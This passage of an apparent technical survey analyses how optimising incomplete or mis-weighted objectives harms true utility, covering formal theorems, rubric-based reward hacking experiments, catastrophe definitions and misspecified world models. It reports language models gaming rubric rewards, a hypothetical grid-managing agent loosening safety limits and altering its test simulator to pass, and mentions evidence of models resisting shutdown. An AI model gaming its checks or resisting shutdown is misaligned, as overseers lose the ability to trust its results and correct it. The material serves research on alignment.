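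Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also give conditions that together guarantee compactness. Sensitivity must never rise as an attribute grows, and it must shrink towards zero. The attributes must contribute separately to utility and to cost, and the cost of a further unit must stay above some fixed positive amount. They see the result as widely relevant because the condition that sensitivity never rises is familiar from economics as diminishing returns or rising costs.

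### Neth's version of the argument

Neth sets out the case against proxies in three steps:

1. Maximising the proxy drives every omitted attribute to its minimum.
2. It is bad if every omitted attribute is at its minimum.
3. So maximising the proxy is bad.

Theorem 1 supplies the first premise. The second needs separate support because it can be false, as the x + 2y example shows. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell support it by appealing to compactness, and Neth has two objections to this.

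One problem is that compactness is too weak a condition, because a lower bound can prevent the harm. Take the constraint 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20 again, with lower bounds of 0, which satisfies compactness. A world that starts at (3, 3) goes from a true utility of 6 to 4.25, which is the kind of loss the argument predicts. But a world that starts at (2, 2) goes from 4 to 4.25, so people end up slightly better off than without optimisation. Stopping early would have been better still, because if the optimiser raises happiness before it reduces beauty, it passes through (4, 2), where true utility is 6.

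The recommender example shows that the outcome depends heavily on the bounds. If the designers could measure three of the four attributes, the system would end with 5.77 of each of those and none of the fourth. Its true utility would be 17.3, up from 16 at the start, even though the proxy would still be incomplete.

Neth also objects that compactness is too strong a condition, because it excludes every utility function that has a floor. If utility can never fall below 0, requiring a utility of at least −1 rules out none of the states that meet the constraint. The remaining set extends without limit towards less happiness and less beauty, so it isn't compact. Yet a floor doesn't prevent harm. Neth replaces x + y with 1/(1 + e^−(x+y)), which keeps utility between 0 and 1 without changing the ranking of any two states. Compactness now fails, but the optimiser still moves the world from (3, 3)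 to a corner that people like less.

Theorem 2 remains mathematically valid despite these objections. It describes what would happen if the lower bounds were low enough, which Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell list as one of its two key criteria. But their further claim that the robot's states will be "unboundedly undesirable in the limit" is too strong. Any fixed set of lower bounds also limits how low true utility can go, because no feasible state can be worse than one with every attribute at its minimum.

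### Minimal Balance and Actual Balance

Neth proposes two other ways to support the second premise. One is Minimal Balance, the condition that in every feasible state with the highest true utility, at least one omitted attribute is above its minimum. Together with Theorem 1, this implies that maximising the proxy never leads to the best state. Neth motivates the condition by comparing the attributes to people dividing a fixed sum. We would expect a good settlement to give something to at least one person who was absent from the negotiation.

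Minimal Balance can fail even when the omitted attribute matters. Neth's example makes x harder to increase, with the constraint 2ˣ⁺³ + 2ʸ ≤ 20, a true utility of x + 2y and lower bounds of 0. People value x, but raising it even slightly above 0 means giving up so much y that the best state has x = 0.

Optimisation can also miss the best state and still improve on the starting one, as happens from (2, 2). But Theorem 1 implies that complete optimisation leaves people worse off than doing nothing if a condition called Actual Balance holds. The condition requires that some omitted attribute starts above its minimum, and that every feasible state with that attribute at its minimum is worse than the start. It holds from (3, 3), because true utility there is 6 and no feasible state without beauty exceeds 4.25, but it fails from (2, 2).

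However, Actual Balance is stronger than the argument needs. In the recommender, the best feasible state without diversity has 5.77 of each of the other attributes and a true utility of 17.3, which is better than the starting value of 16. The same is true of well-being, so Actual Balance fails, yet the system still ends at a true utility of 14.1. The recommender does meet a weaker condition, that the starting state is better than every feasible state in which all the omitted attributes are at their minimum. This is enough because, under Theorem 1, all the omitted attributes are driven down together.

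The balance conditions also require less precise values. Compactness survives only limited changes to the utility scale, such as a new unit or zero point. Actual Balance survives any change that keeps the ranking of states, and Minimal Balance survives any change that keeps the best states best. In the greenhouse example, neighbours who can't put a number on groundwater could still be sure that no crop would make up for dry wells.

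That judgement has to come from people who know what the objective leaves out. Neth appeals to the idea that the present state of the world is at least somewhat well-rounded, and that there is often some reason for the way things are. This is plausible for one of Neth's examples, a department that publishes reasonable papers. If it started to maximise only the number of papers, it could flood journals with variations on one result, which few people would consider better research. The idea is less convincing where things are already bad, because a community with little to lose in the omitted attributes may benefit from a crude proxy.

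### Two measures of loss

Neth also defines two measures of the true utility lost by maximising a proxy. Let s* be the state that maximises the proxy. Ideal proxy loss is the highest true utility of any feasible state minus the true utility of s*. Actual proxy loss is the true utility of the starting state minus that of s*.

In the example with happiness and beauty, the best state has 3.32 of each and a true utility of 6.64. Ideal proxy loss is therefore 2.40 from any starting point. Actual proxy loss is 1.75 from (3, 3) and −0.25 from (2, 2), where the negative loss means people gained. In the recommender example, the ideal loss is 5.9 and the actual loss is 1.9.

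The ideal loss is the most utility worth giving up to find out what people really value and maximise that. In the first example the proxy loses 2.40, so giving up 2 units would be worthwhile, but if it took 3, the proxy would be the better choice. Working out either loss requires values for true utility, which people who rely on a proxy usually don't have. Both definitions also assume that only one state maximises the proxy. If there are several, Neth suggests using the worst of them.

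### What the theorems assume

These results all describe where optimisation ends, not how long it takes to get there. Optimising a proxy could improve things for a century before it began to do harm. Neth accepts this and adds that any result about the short run would need more specific assumptions about the path the optimiser takes.

Real systems don't optimise completely either. Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, list three reasons why a trained model almost never fully satisfies its training objective: the model has limited capacity, the training data are finite, and the training algorithm finds only an approximate solution. Falling short can help, since a recommender that stopped at a proxy score of 10 could be at the best possible state. But the designers can't tell from the score that they should stop at 10, and Maier and colleagues argue that nobody can locate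 such a point in advance.

The model also leaves out uncertainty, since the robot knows the effect of everything it does. Neth sketches an extension in which each number in the list is the expected value of an attribute, and the same proofs still hold. But true utility can then depend only on those expected values, so it can't reflect a preference about how attributes vary together, such as not wanting the wells to run low in the same week that the crop fails.

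Finally, only the robot can change anything in the model. In the real world, rain refills aquifers and users leave platforms they dislike. Such changes may keep an omitted attribute from falling to its minimum, but Neth thinks it unwise to count on them, because outside changes can just as easily make a proxy less reliable.

### Experiments with language models

Researchers have recently measured this kind of loss in trained systems. In the study closest to the recommender example, *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained language models to win the approval of simulated audiences. On simulated social media, a 7.5 per cent gain in engagement came with 188.6 per cent more disinformation. The problem appeared even when the models were explicitly told to stay truthful.

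In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) looked more directly at what an objective leaves out. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open language model, to answer medical questions. Each question had a rubric, a list of weighted criteria such as mentioning a certain fact. A second language model checked each answer against the rubric, and the reward was the weighted share of criteria the answer met.

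Three stronger models then compared the trained model's answers with those of the original. They preferred the trained model on 85.8 per cent of questions when given the rubric, but preferred the original on 78.4 per cent without it. Since the same three models judged both times, the difference came from the rubric's criteria.

On scales from 1 to 7, completeness rose by 1.07 points after training, while conciseness fell by 2.91, relevance by 1.10, factual correctness by 0.85 and overall quality by 1.02. The rubrics help explain this pattern. In a sample of 500 questions, 90.2 per cent of the rubric weight rewarded an answer for containing something, and only 8.6 per cent went to criteria about errors or unwanted content. Listing what a good answer should include is much easier than listing all the ways it can go wrong. Conciseness, which fell the most, competes most directly with completeness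 because every added sentence makes an answer longer.

The evidence has some weaknesses. The judges were language models and may share blind spots. Mahmoud and colleagues trained each version of the model only once, and they describe the link between the rubrics' contents and the loss of quality as a correlation.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) repeats the result with more training runs and a different measure of quality. Across three runs that trained Qwen3-4B on medical rubrics, the model's average score on that kind of rubric rose from 26.6 to 32.1, but its average score on physician-written criteria not used in training fell from 54.1 to 26.0. A larger 8B model showed the same pattern. Given only the message "My baby has a fever", the trained 4B model wrote more than 10,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for the case. One criterion was that the advice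 to seek care should not be buried in text, and nothing in the training rubrics forbade burying it.

In a further set of runs, the score on the physicians' criteria dropped from 55.8 to 35.9 within the first 50 of 300 training steps. Harm can therefore appear well before optimisation is complete, although the theorems guarantee it only in the long run.

The loss came partly from omissions and partly from how the reward combined the criteria. The standard reward adds up the points for separate criteria, so a model can make up for missing the crucial decision by earning easy points elsewhere. When the researchers grouped the same criteria and gave credit only for complete groups, the score on the physicians' criteria rose from 26.0 to 34.9, recovering about a third of the loss.

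Using the same kind of additive reward, the researchers found that scores on the held-out criteria fell by 28.9 points in medicine, 11.2 in science and 7.1 in dialogue, but rose by 16.0 in writing. They don't know why the writing scores rose, but suggest that the writing models may have worked the extra material into the text, while the medical models tacked it on.

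## Whether revising or completing the objective removes the harm

The theorems on subset proxies assume that designers write an incomplete objective once and let the robot optimise it forever. Designers can instead revise the objective as the world changes, include every attribute from the start, or give the robot far more information about what people want.

### Revising the objective along the way

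Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell choose which attributes to include in a revised proxy by comparing their sensitivities. The sensitivity of attribute i is the extra utility per unit of extra budget, (∂U/∂sᵢ) / (∂C/∂sᵢ). The results below assume the same compactness condition as before, and also that U is concave and C is convex, which roughly means that returns diminish and marginal costs rise.

The simplest remedy is to stop the robot from changing the omitted attributes. The proxy is then true utility with those attributes fixed at their starting levels, so the two are equal in every state the robot can reach, and a gain in one is a gain in the other. A recommender that starts at (2, 2, 6, 6) and can't change diversity or well-being ends at (3.74, 3.74, 6, 6), where true utility is 19.5 out of 20. From (7, 7, 1, 1), however, the same rule allows no improvement, because the system has already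 used its whole budget and diversity and well-being have to stay at 1. The rule also requires the robot to avoid affecting a large and unknown set of attributes, which Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell expect to remain difficult.

Another model has a robot that can change everything and people who check the state of the world at regular intervals. At each check, they either keep the proxy, replace it or switch the robot off. These checks don't help against a worst-case robot. The robot only has to increase its proxy, so it could raise revenue at a rate of ε while lowering diversity at a rate of 1/ε. With ε = 0.01, each unit of revenue would come with a loss of 10,000 units of diversity. However short the interval between checks, some ε is small enough to make the damage exceed the gain. The best result people can guarantee is no change, which they get by switching the robot off at once.

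Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore assume that the robot is efficient, meaning it doesn't destroy resources. It may still cut diversity, but only to free resources for more revenue or engagement. They prove that if the proxy consists of the J attributes with the highest sensitivities, then near the present state every efficient move that raises the proxy also raises true utility. Such a move shifts resources from attributes where they add less utility to attributes where they add more. Sensitivities change as the robot moves, which introduces an error. But the error grows with the square of the distance moved, while the gain grows in proportion to the distance, so for small moves the gain exceeds the error.

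At (2, 2, 6, 6), revenue and engagement have the highest sensitivities, so the designers' original proxy happens to be the right one at first. At (7, 7, 1, 1), their sensitivities are only 1/14, compared with 1/2 for diversity and well-being, so the proxy should consist of those two instead. People can link many such steps if the robot changes the world slowly enough between checks.

This process can get stuck below the optimum. At (4, 4, 4, 7.2), the first three attributes have equal sensitivities, so a proxy with two of them would let the robot reduce the third for no benefit. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell avoid this by combining the two remedies. They build the proxy from the most and the least sensitive attributes, and the robot holds all the others fixed. The table shows the result if the robot fully optimises each pair before the next revision.

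| Attributes in the proxy | Resulting state | True utility |
|---|---|---|
| None yet | (4, 4, 4, 7.2) | 19.2 |
| First and fourth | (5.8, 4, 4, 5.8) | 19.7 |
| Second and fourth | (5.8, 5, 4, 5) | 19.8 |
| First and third | (5, 5, 5, 5) | 20 |

This procedure provably converges to the best feasible state. True utility never falls and cannot exceed its maximum, so it must converge to some value. If two attributes still had different sensitivities at that point, pairing them would raise utility further, so all the sensitivities must be equal. Because U is concave and C is convex, when the budget is fully used this is possible only at the optimum.

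### What revision requires people to measure

Neth objects that people use proxies because they can't measure everything they value, yet these procedures require them to measure all of it, since any attribute may become the most sensitive one. Working out sensitivities also requires knowing true utility. And if nobody can measure an attribute, it is hard to see how a robot could hold it fixed.

This objection is strong for community well-being, which the recommender's designers left out because they couldn't measure it, but weaker when designers leave attributes out because there are too many to list. Designers who can measure a hundred attributes but can only write a good objective for five at a time would benefit from changing which five it covers. They could choose the five from a ranking of sensitivities without knowing the exact values, but they would still need the right trade-offs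 among the five.

Neth also describes a less demanding strategy, which he calls chill optimisation. People build the best proxy they can, let the system maximise it, stop when things seem to be getting worse, and then try to build a better proxy. They only need to know whether true utility is rising or falling.

Chill optimisation guarantees less, since it may never reach the best state and true utility may fall from the first step. Its effects can also arrive late, as when a well runs dry months after the pumping that emptied it. Even if people notice a decline, they may not know its cause, since a drought would also lower the water level. The strategy also depends on being able to switch the system off. Neth mentions some evidence that language models resist shutdown, though it is unclear how much of this is role-play. He thinks ensuring that a system can be switched off is probably easier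 than finding the ideal proxy for every state.

Another option is to require good results on several proxies at once. This helps if the proxies have different faults, but it doesn't protect an attribute that all of them omit.

### Including every attribute

Even if designers include everything people care about in the objective, they can still get the trade-offs wrong. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) studies this case using "tradeoff proxies", which are continuous and strictly increasing in every attribute that true utility depends on, but may weigh those attributes differently than true utility does.

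The paper calls a proxy η-catastrophic if, for every starting distribution and every kind of optimiser, the expected true utility ends up at η or lower as optimising power grows without limit. The Pareto frontier is the set of states where no attribute can rise without another falling. The paper proves that if the feasible states are bounded, an η-catastrophic tradeoff proxy exists exactly when some state on this frontier has a true utility of η or less.

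The maximum of a tradeoff proxy must be on the frontier, because from anywhere else the optimiser could raise one attribute without lowering the others. It is harder to prove that any point on the frontier, however bad, is the unique maximum of some tradeoff proxy. To do this, Cross and colleagues construct a surface that touches the feasible region only at the chosen point, and then a strictly increasing function that has this surface as one of its contours.

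In their example, an AI system runs a restaurant's kitchen on a fixed budget. It has accurate data on the number of meals served and on customer satisfaction, and its training has made it value both. It can buy expensive ingredients and serve fewer, better meals, or buy cheap ones and serve more. The frontier includes a point with the most meals and the least satisfaction. Some function that rises with both attributes has its highest value there, so the system could give up on satisfaction entirely even though its objective rewards satisfaction.

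The same can happen to the recommender. Let r, e, d and w be revenue, engagement, diversity and well-being, and take the proxy 2r² + e² + d² + w², which rises with all four attributes. When the system has spent its whole budget, the squares add up to 100, so the proxy equals 100 + r². Its maximum is at (10, 0, 0, 0), where true utility is 10, which is worse than the 14.1 that resulted from leaving out diversity and well-being.

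But smaller errors in the weights do much less damage in this example. If the proxy is a weighted sum that gives revenue twice the weight of each other attribute, true utility rises from 16 to 18.9. If revenue gets ten times the weight, true utility falls to 12.8. Including an attribute therefore helps considerably if its weight is roughly right.

Cross and colleagues stress that the shape of the feasible region also matters. In their example, the true utility is 2a + b and the proxy is a + 2b. On the straight budget line a + b = 5, maximizing the proxy gives a = 0 and a true utility of 5, half the maximum. On the curve a² + b² = 25, it gives a true utility of 8.9 out of a possible 11.2, because each additional unit of b requires giving up more a than the last.

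True utility can fall to its minimum only in a region that includes a state that is neither better in every respect nor worse in every respect than any other state. The recommender has no such state, since (10, 0, 0, 0) is still better than (0, 0, 0, 0). Cross and colleagues consider such regions unnatural, but say the same of regions in which no tradeoff proxy does serious harm.

Even careful people can specify the wrong trade-offs. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, point out that reward functions often mix what people want for its own sake with what they believe will help them get it. For example, a grower rating a greenhouse might give marks for watering because it usually helps plants. The paper shows, in a simple example, that even slightly confusing means with ends can produce a reward function that, when optimised, leads to poor results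 as measured by the true reward function.

### Errors too small for a test to catch

Perhaps designers could test an objective against people's judgements and reject it if the two disagree too often. Cross and colleagues examine this approach in two further models where the agent assigns values to complete world states, so its objective omits nothing.

In one of these models, the world has finitely many states. The example is a railway junction with two switches and two approaching trains, which gives four possible settings. People value these at 0.9, 0.7, 0.4 and 0, and the setting valued at 0 causes a crash. An agent agrees with them about the first three but values the crash at 1. It is wrong about only a quarter of the states, but it prefers the crash to the other three.

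A Boltzmann optimiser, one of the types that Cross and colleagues' definition covers, illustrates the effect of optimising power. It starts with all four settings equally likely, multiplies the probability of each by e^(kg), where g is the agent's value for that setting and k is the optimising power, and rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. The probability of a crash rises from 25 per cent at k = 0 to 31 per cent at k = 1, 70 per cent at k = 10 and 99 per cent at k = 50.

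If people regard no state as perfect, a single wrong value is enough to make an objective catastrophic, so a test that tolerates even one error cannot exclude every catastrophic objective. Twenty on/off switches have more than a million settings, and the test would have to confirm the agent's value for each. If people regard some states as perfect, a catastrophic objective must be wrong about all of them and at least one other state, so a test can tolerate some errors.

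The other model has continuously many states, such as the positions of a fixed number of atoms in a box. Values range from 0 to 1 and change continuously from state to state. The test samples states at random and accepts an objective if the probability that it differs from people's values by more than α is below β. Cross and colleagues prove that for any positive α and β, some objective passes the test and is catastrophic in the full sense, meaning that strong optimisation leads to the worst state.

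The proof constructs such an objective from people's own values. It trims the highest values slightly, by less than α, then adds a spike at the worst state that rises to 1, so that this state becomes the unique maximum. The spike can be made so thin that a random sample will almost never include it. The proof also adds a thin dip elsewhere so that the values still range from 0 to 1. Testing the worst state directly would rule out this objective, but an objective with a spike just beside that state would do nearly as much harm.

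Cross and colleagues say they have shown only that such objectives exist, not that training is likely to produce them. They call the one in their proof "not particularly natural", and expect the most natural objectives that pass a strict test to be well aligned. Estimating the danger would require a probability distribution over the objectives that training might produce. They consider a distribution that favours simple functions, but how simple a function is depends on the language used to describe it, so a preference for simplicity wouldn't be enough to estimate the danger.

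The spike theorem is therefore weak evidence about any actual system. It does show that a low error rate on random samples can't by itself guarantee safety against an unlimited optimiser, because the optimiser selects the states where the objective is highest rather than sampling at random. An error that raises the objective in a state makes that state more likely to be selected.

### How many bits a safe objective needs

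In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) ask how much information about people's preferences an objective must contain before a very capable agent can safely maximise it. They consider consequentialist objectives, which score outcomes regardless of the actions that led to them. The designers fix the objective in advance, and the agent then learns how its environment works and picks the policy with the highest expected score.

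Marklund and colleagues compare the agent's performance with two reference points. Contemporary value is the best expected true reward from a policy chosen without any information about the environment or people's preferences. For example, a humanoid robot controlled by an untrained neural network would probably fall over and lie there, which is useless but harmless. Primordial value is the best expected true reward from an agent that knows the environment thoroughly but maximises a reward function unrelated to what people want. Such a superintelligent robot might rearrange the world into something nobody would recognise. They assume that primordial value is close to zero and contemporary value is well above it, and they count performance as catastrophic if it falls below a threshold t between the two.

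The bound also depends on attainability. The attainability of an outcome is the highest probability with which an agent that knows the environment could bring it about, and its expected attainability is the average of this over the environments the agent might face. Let p be the highest expected attainability of any outcome, and let q be the primordial value plus half the standard deviation of the reward behind it. If the agent's expected true reward is at least t, the objective must contain at least

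(1/p) · [t log₂(t/q) + (1 − t) log₂((1 − t)/(1 − q))]

bits of information about the true reward function. Information here means mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. An objective that designers build from a message of k bits can't contain more than k bits of it, whether the message is computer code or a set of human ratings.

The factor in square brackets grows as safe outcomes become rarer, since finding one then takes more information. The factor 1/p reflects the need for a contingency plan. Marklund and colleagues explain this with a simplified case in which outcomes are divided at random into 1/p groups and the agent can reach only one group, but the designers don't know which. An objective that ranks one safe outcome above all others doesn't help if the agent can't reach that outcome, so the objective must rank a safe outcome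 highest in nearly every group.

With t = 0.5 and q = 0.001, the bracket comes to about 4 bits. If p is one in a million, the objective needs at least 4 million bits, or half a megabyte, which designers could easily provide. Marklund and colleagues get far larger numbers for a coding agent that maintains a company's software. An outcome here is the whole future record of prompts, data and logs, which might take terabytes to specify, and a contingency plan might need millions or billions of such outcomes. But the bound counts only the bits needed to pick out some safe outcome, which can be far fewer than the bits needed to describe one completely. The total is prohibitive only if safe outcomes are extraordinarily rare or attainability is extraordinarily low.

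The theorem also assumes that rewards are independent across outcomes, so learning that one outcome is bad gives no information about any other. This is false of most human preferences. Someone who knows that the neighbours object to losing two metres of groundwater can work out that they would object to losing three. The theorem further assumes that the true reward function is independent of what the agent can bring about.

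Marklund and colleagues extend the result to a limited kind of generalisation. They divide the outcomes into cells. All outcomes in a cell have the same reward, and the rewards of different cells are independent. The same bound holds, with p as the highest expected attainability of a cell. They argue that this generalisation may help very little. In a deterministic environment, if the outcomes in a cell are either all attainable or all unattainable, the cell is no easier to reach than a single outcome.

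Most of the argument depends on that condition. Suppose instead that a cell contains a million outcomes, each attainable with a probability of one in a million, independently of the others. The probability that at least one is attainable is 63 per cent, so 1/p falls from a million to about 1.6. Real cases presumably lie between these two, and Marklund and colleagues leave other forms of generalisation to future work. The bound explains precisely why specifying a safe objective could be hard, but it doesn't establish how hard it is in practice.

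Their example of a failure is easier to assess. A coding agent manages the software of an electricity grid, and its objective rewards few outages and good results on periodic simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns that occur when a sensor reading crosses a safety limit. The agent loosens the limits, which reduces outages, and then alters the simulator so that the code still passes. The grid is now at risk of a catastrophic blackout. Designers could correct the objective once they knew of this failure, but Marklund and colleagues argue that there are too many possible failures to exclude in advance. An agent that made random changes would do little damage, since even getting a code change accepted takes skill.

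### Less capability, or more feedback

If the danger comes from competence, limiting competence should reduce it. Marklund and colleagues prove a result of this kind, which they call Goldilocks' Law. The agent starts from the best policies available without information and is penalised for departing from them, so it departs only as far as the gain in its objective justifies the penalty. A parameter λ sets the optimisation pressure, and a lower λ keeps the agent closer to the starting policies. For any positive limit on the number of bits in the objective, however small, some objective within the limit and some value of λ let the agent do better than contemporary value. The main condition is that some of the starting policies may turn out to be better than others.

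Developers already do something similar when they penalise a language model for moving too far from its pretrained version, or stop its training early. But the theorem only establishes that a suitable objective and level of pressure exist. It doesn't show how to find them or how large the gain would be. A tighter limit on capability also reduces the good an agent can do.

The information bound doesn't apply to revising the objective, because it assumes that designers specify the objective once, before the agent learns about the environment. An agent that keeps learning what people want could get feedback on its actions, ask about outcomes it is unsure of, and infer people's preferences from its surroundings. It would need guidance only for the environment it is in, rather than a contingency plan for every possible one. Marklund and colleagues regard this as a promising way to reduce risk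 without giving up capability, but whether it can prevent catastrophe remains an open question. This approach would also face Neth's problem whenever people can't tell what state an omitted attribute is in.

### What counts as a catastrophe

"Catastrophe" means different things in these results. For Cross and colleagues, a full catastrophe is the worst possible value, and η can be any level below the best. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) argue in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* that the worst possible value is the wrong comparison, because only a malicious agent would aim for it. The usual worry about AI is that a system pursuing another goal will do great harm as a by-product.

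An early version of *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* used a definition based on what a very capable agent would achieve with a goal unrelated to human preferences. That definition was later rejected because it relies on facts about the environment that aren't obvious.

Their new definition uses two other reference values. Baseline value is the expected value if nobody deploys the agent and people carry on as before. Orthogonal value is the expected value of a course of events that has nothing to do with people's preferences. Formally, these events follow the simplest probability distribution, the one that the shortest computer program can describe, and are independent of what people want. Performance V is η-catastrophic, for η between 0 and 1, if

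V ≤ η · (orthogonal value) + (1 − η) · (baseline value).

η is the share of the gap between baseline and orthogonal value that the agent destroys. A robot that knocks over a vase lowers performance below baseline, but only by a tiny share of this gap.

Marklund and colleagues illustrate this with Minecraft, a computer game about building with blocks. Suppose a player spends a long time building a city, then brings in an AI assistant. A very short program can fill the world with random blocks or with empty air, and either would destroy the city. But neither would produce the city this player would hate most, where every building looks like a giant spider. Orthogonal value is therefore far below baseline but well above the worst case.

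Under this definition, the recommender's losses can be measured against the gap between the baseline value and the orthogonal one. Suppose the baseline value is 16, the true utility of the chronological feed, and the state (0, 0, 0, 0) stands in for the orthogonal one. Leaving out diversity and well-being reduces true utility to 14.1, a loss of 12 per cent of the gap. The tradeoff proxy that ended at (10, 0, 0, 0) loses 38 per cent. Neither loss is a full catastrophe in Cross and colleagues' terms.

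Which distribution is simplest depends on the programming language, and someone could invent a language in which the best possible city has the shortest description. Marklund and colleagues dismiss such languages as pathological and expect all common ones to give similar results. The definition is also meaningful only if baseline value is higher than orthogonal value. When people have little to lose, this gap is narrow, so a small absolute loss can have a high η.

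## World models that omit a cause

Even with the right objective, one that scores every outcome as the people affected would, the greenhouse controller can choose badly if its model omits something that changes what its actions do. Learning more about what people want does not correct the wrong predictions that result.

### A hidden common cause

The controller learns from 100 weeks of records from when the grower worked the vents by hand. The records don't include sunlight. The grower opened the vents in 40 of the 50 sunny weeks but in only 10 of the 50 dull ones. Opening the vents reduced the crop by 5 kilograms in either kind of week.

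| | Sunny weeks | Dull weeks | Average in the records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vents open | 95 kg (40 weeks) | 55 kg (10 weeks) | 87 kg |
| Vents closed | 100 kg (10 weeks) | 60 kg (40 weeks) | 68 kg |

The controller has only the averages in the last column, so it estimates that opening the vents adds 19 kilograms. Sunlight caused both the open vents and the heavy crops, but the model attributes sunlight's effect on the crops to the vents.

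More records of this kind would not help, because the same habits would produce the same 19 kilograms. An experiment would help. If the controller tossed a coin each week to decide whether to open the vents, they would be open equally often in sunny and dull weeks. The averages would then be 75 kilograms with the vents open and 80 with them closed, and the controller would learn the right effect without any concept of sunlight.

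A controller that follows its model never runs this experiment. It opens the vents every week and harvests 75 kilograms on average, not the 87 it predicted. Even after it corrects that prediction, it keeps the vents open because 75 is still higher than 68, its old estimate for closed vents.

### Where belief settles

A Bayesian learner with many hypotheses might seem better protected, but realizability fails if none of them includes the missing cause. Under fairly general conditions, its belief then settles on the hypothesis with the smallest Kullback–Leibler divergence from the truth. For a true distribution P and a hypothesis Q, this divergence is

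KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) · log₂(P(x)/Q(x)),

the average number of bits by which Q predicts an observation worse than P does. Berk (1966) was the first to study this case, according to *Performance Bounds for Parameter Estimation under Misspecified Models* (2017). Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006), in *Misspecification in infinite-dimensional Bayesian statistics*, proved a version for models with infinitely many dimensions.

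The reason is that each observation multiplies the odds between two hypotheses by the ratio of the probabilities they gave it, so the logarithm of the odds grows, on average, by the difference between their divergences. In the earlier example of the misted beds, suppose the true probability that a bed does well is 0.55, not 1/2. The divergence is then 0.14 bits for the hypothesis of 1/3 and 0.04 bits for 2/3. The log odds in favour of 2/3 grow by an average of 0.1 bits per bed, and after 1,000 beds the odds are typically around 2¹⁰⁰ to 1. The controller is then almost certain that the probability is 2/3, which is 0.12 too high.

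Jewson (2026), in *Bayesian inference under model misspecification*, explains that the learner's stated uncertainty becomes unreliable in this situation, and that collecting more data generally doesn't help. A 95 per cent credible set should contain the right value 95 per cent of the time, but under misspecification the real figure can be arbitrarily far from 95 per cent (*A comparison of learning rate selection methods in generalized Bayesian inference*, 2020). One repair is to raise the probability of the data to a power w below 1 before updating. With w = 1/2, 1,000 beds count as 500. This makes the controller less confident, but its belief still approaches 2/3.

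The controller may also settle on a hypothesis that is the wrong one to act on. Suppose it has two hypotheses about winter nights. Hypothesis A correctly gives high humidity a probability of 1/2, but gives frost 0.1 per cent when the true probability is 1 per cent. Hypothesis B is right about frost but gives high humidity 0.7. If humidity and frost are independent, A's divergence from the truth is 0.02 bits a night and B's is 0.13. After a year, the evidence favours A by about 38 bits on average, or odds of hundreds of billions to one.

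Heating the greenhouse costs £5 a night, and a frost without heating kills £1,000 worth of plants. The true expected loss from frost is £10 a night, so heating is worthwhile. Under hypothesis A, the expected loss is only £1, so a controller that uses it leaves the heating off. Hypothesis B would have led to the right decision. Divergence measures how badly a hypothesis predicts the data on average, without weighting errors by their cost.

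Jewson describes a second repair, which scores hypotheses by the loss that matters for the task instead of by the probability they gave the data. Jiang and Tanner proved in 2008 that a version of this, with the rate of classification errors as the loss, improves predictions under misspecification. In the frost example, scoring each hypothesis by the money its decisions lose would favour B. But this requires designers to know the costs before learning begins, and it wouldn't have corrected the error about the vents, because the grower's records there favour the wrong action whatever the score.

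Sometimes a learner doesn't converge even on the least bad hypothesis. Grünwald and Langford, in *Suboptimal Behavior of Bayes and MDL in Classification under Misspecification*, construct a problem in which some examples are easy and others hard, while the learner's model assumes that a classifier is equally likely to err on every example. The best classifier is wrong 20 per cent of the time. Infinitely many others are wrong nearly 36 per cent of the time, but only on hard examples. With so many of them, there is almost always one that has made no errors on the data so far, and the learner prefers it. That classifier errs on new data, but by then the learner has another bad one that has made no errors. The learner's error rate stays near 36 per cent however much data it gets, although a different learning rule finds the best classifier from the same data. The construction needs an infinite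 set of classifiers and a particular kind of prior, so it doesn't show that this failure is common.

### The optimizer's curse

Planning makes prediction errors worse because the action with the highest predicted value is likely to be one that the planner has overrated. Strong optimisation makes errors in an objective worse for the same reason. Smith and Winkler (2006) showed in *The Optimizer's Curse* that the chosen action is likely to be overrated even if the estimate for each action is right on average.

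Let Vᵢ be the estimated value of action i and μᵢ its true value. Let c be the action with the highest estimate and b the action that is truly best. Then V_c is at least V_b, and μ_c is at most μ_b, so

V_c − μ_c ≥ V_b − μ_b.

The right-hand side is zero on average because the estimates are unbiased. The left-hand side, the amount by which the planner overrates its choice, is therefore at least zero on average.

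Suppose all the options have the same true value and the errors in their estimates are independent and normally distributed, with a standard deviation of 1. A planner that picks the option with the highest estimate will overrate it by an average of 0.85 when there are 3 options and 1.54 when there are 10 (Ben-Haim, 2019, *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, using Smith and Winkler's figures). With 1,000 options, the average is 3.24. If each estimate of a crop has a standard error of 10 kilograms, the plan with the highest estimate out of 1,000 will produce, on average, about 32 kilograms less than predicted.

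The effect is smaller when the options' true values differ. With three options worth −1, 0 and 1, the average overestimate is 0.54 and the planner picks the best option 73 per cent of the time. Smith and Winkler originally gave 0.22 for this case, but in a 2007 correction they traced that figure to an error in their simulation. The effect is also smaller when the options share errors, because an error that raises every estimate equally doesn't change which option the planner picks.

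A planner can overrate the plan it chooses without choosing badly. If all 1,000 plans have the same true value, the chosen plan turns out worse than estimated, but no other plan would have been better. The planner does worse than it could have when some estimates are much less reliable than others. Suppose a planner has 1,000 unfamiliar plans with a true value of 0 and one familiar plan whose value of 2 is estimated without error. The highest estimate among the unfamiliar plans will almost certainly exceed 2, so the planner will reject the only good plan.

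Smith and Winkler's remedy is to combine each estimate with a prior belief about true values. If the prior for the unfamiliar plans is normal with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.5, Bayes' rule multiplies their estimates by 0.2. An estimate of 3.24 becomes 0.65, and the planner chooses the familiar plan. Ben-Haim asks where the planner would get these probability distributions. This is a serious difficulty when the model omits a cause, because a planner that doesn't know about the cause will also misjudge how large its errors are.

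A missing cause can also bias errors in one direction, unlike random noise. If the controller can open the vents in any of the next ten weeks, opening them in all ten scores highest under its model. The model predicts a gain of 190 kilograms over keeping them closed, but the plan actually produces 50 kilograms less. Searching more plans makes this worse, because the plan that relies most on the mistaken effect gets the highest score.

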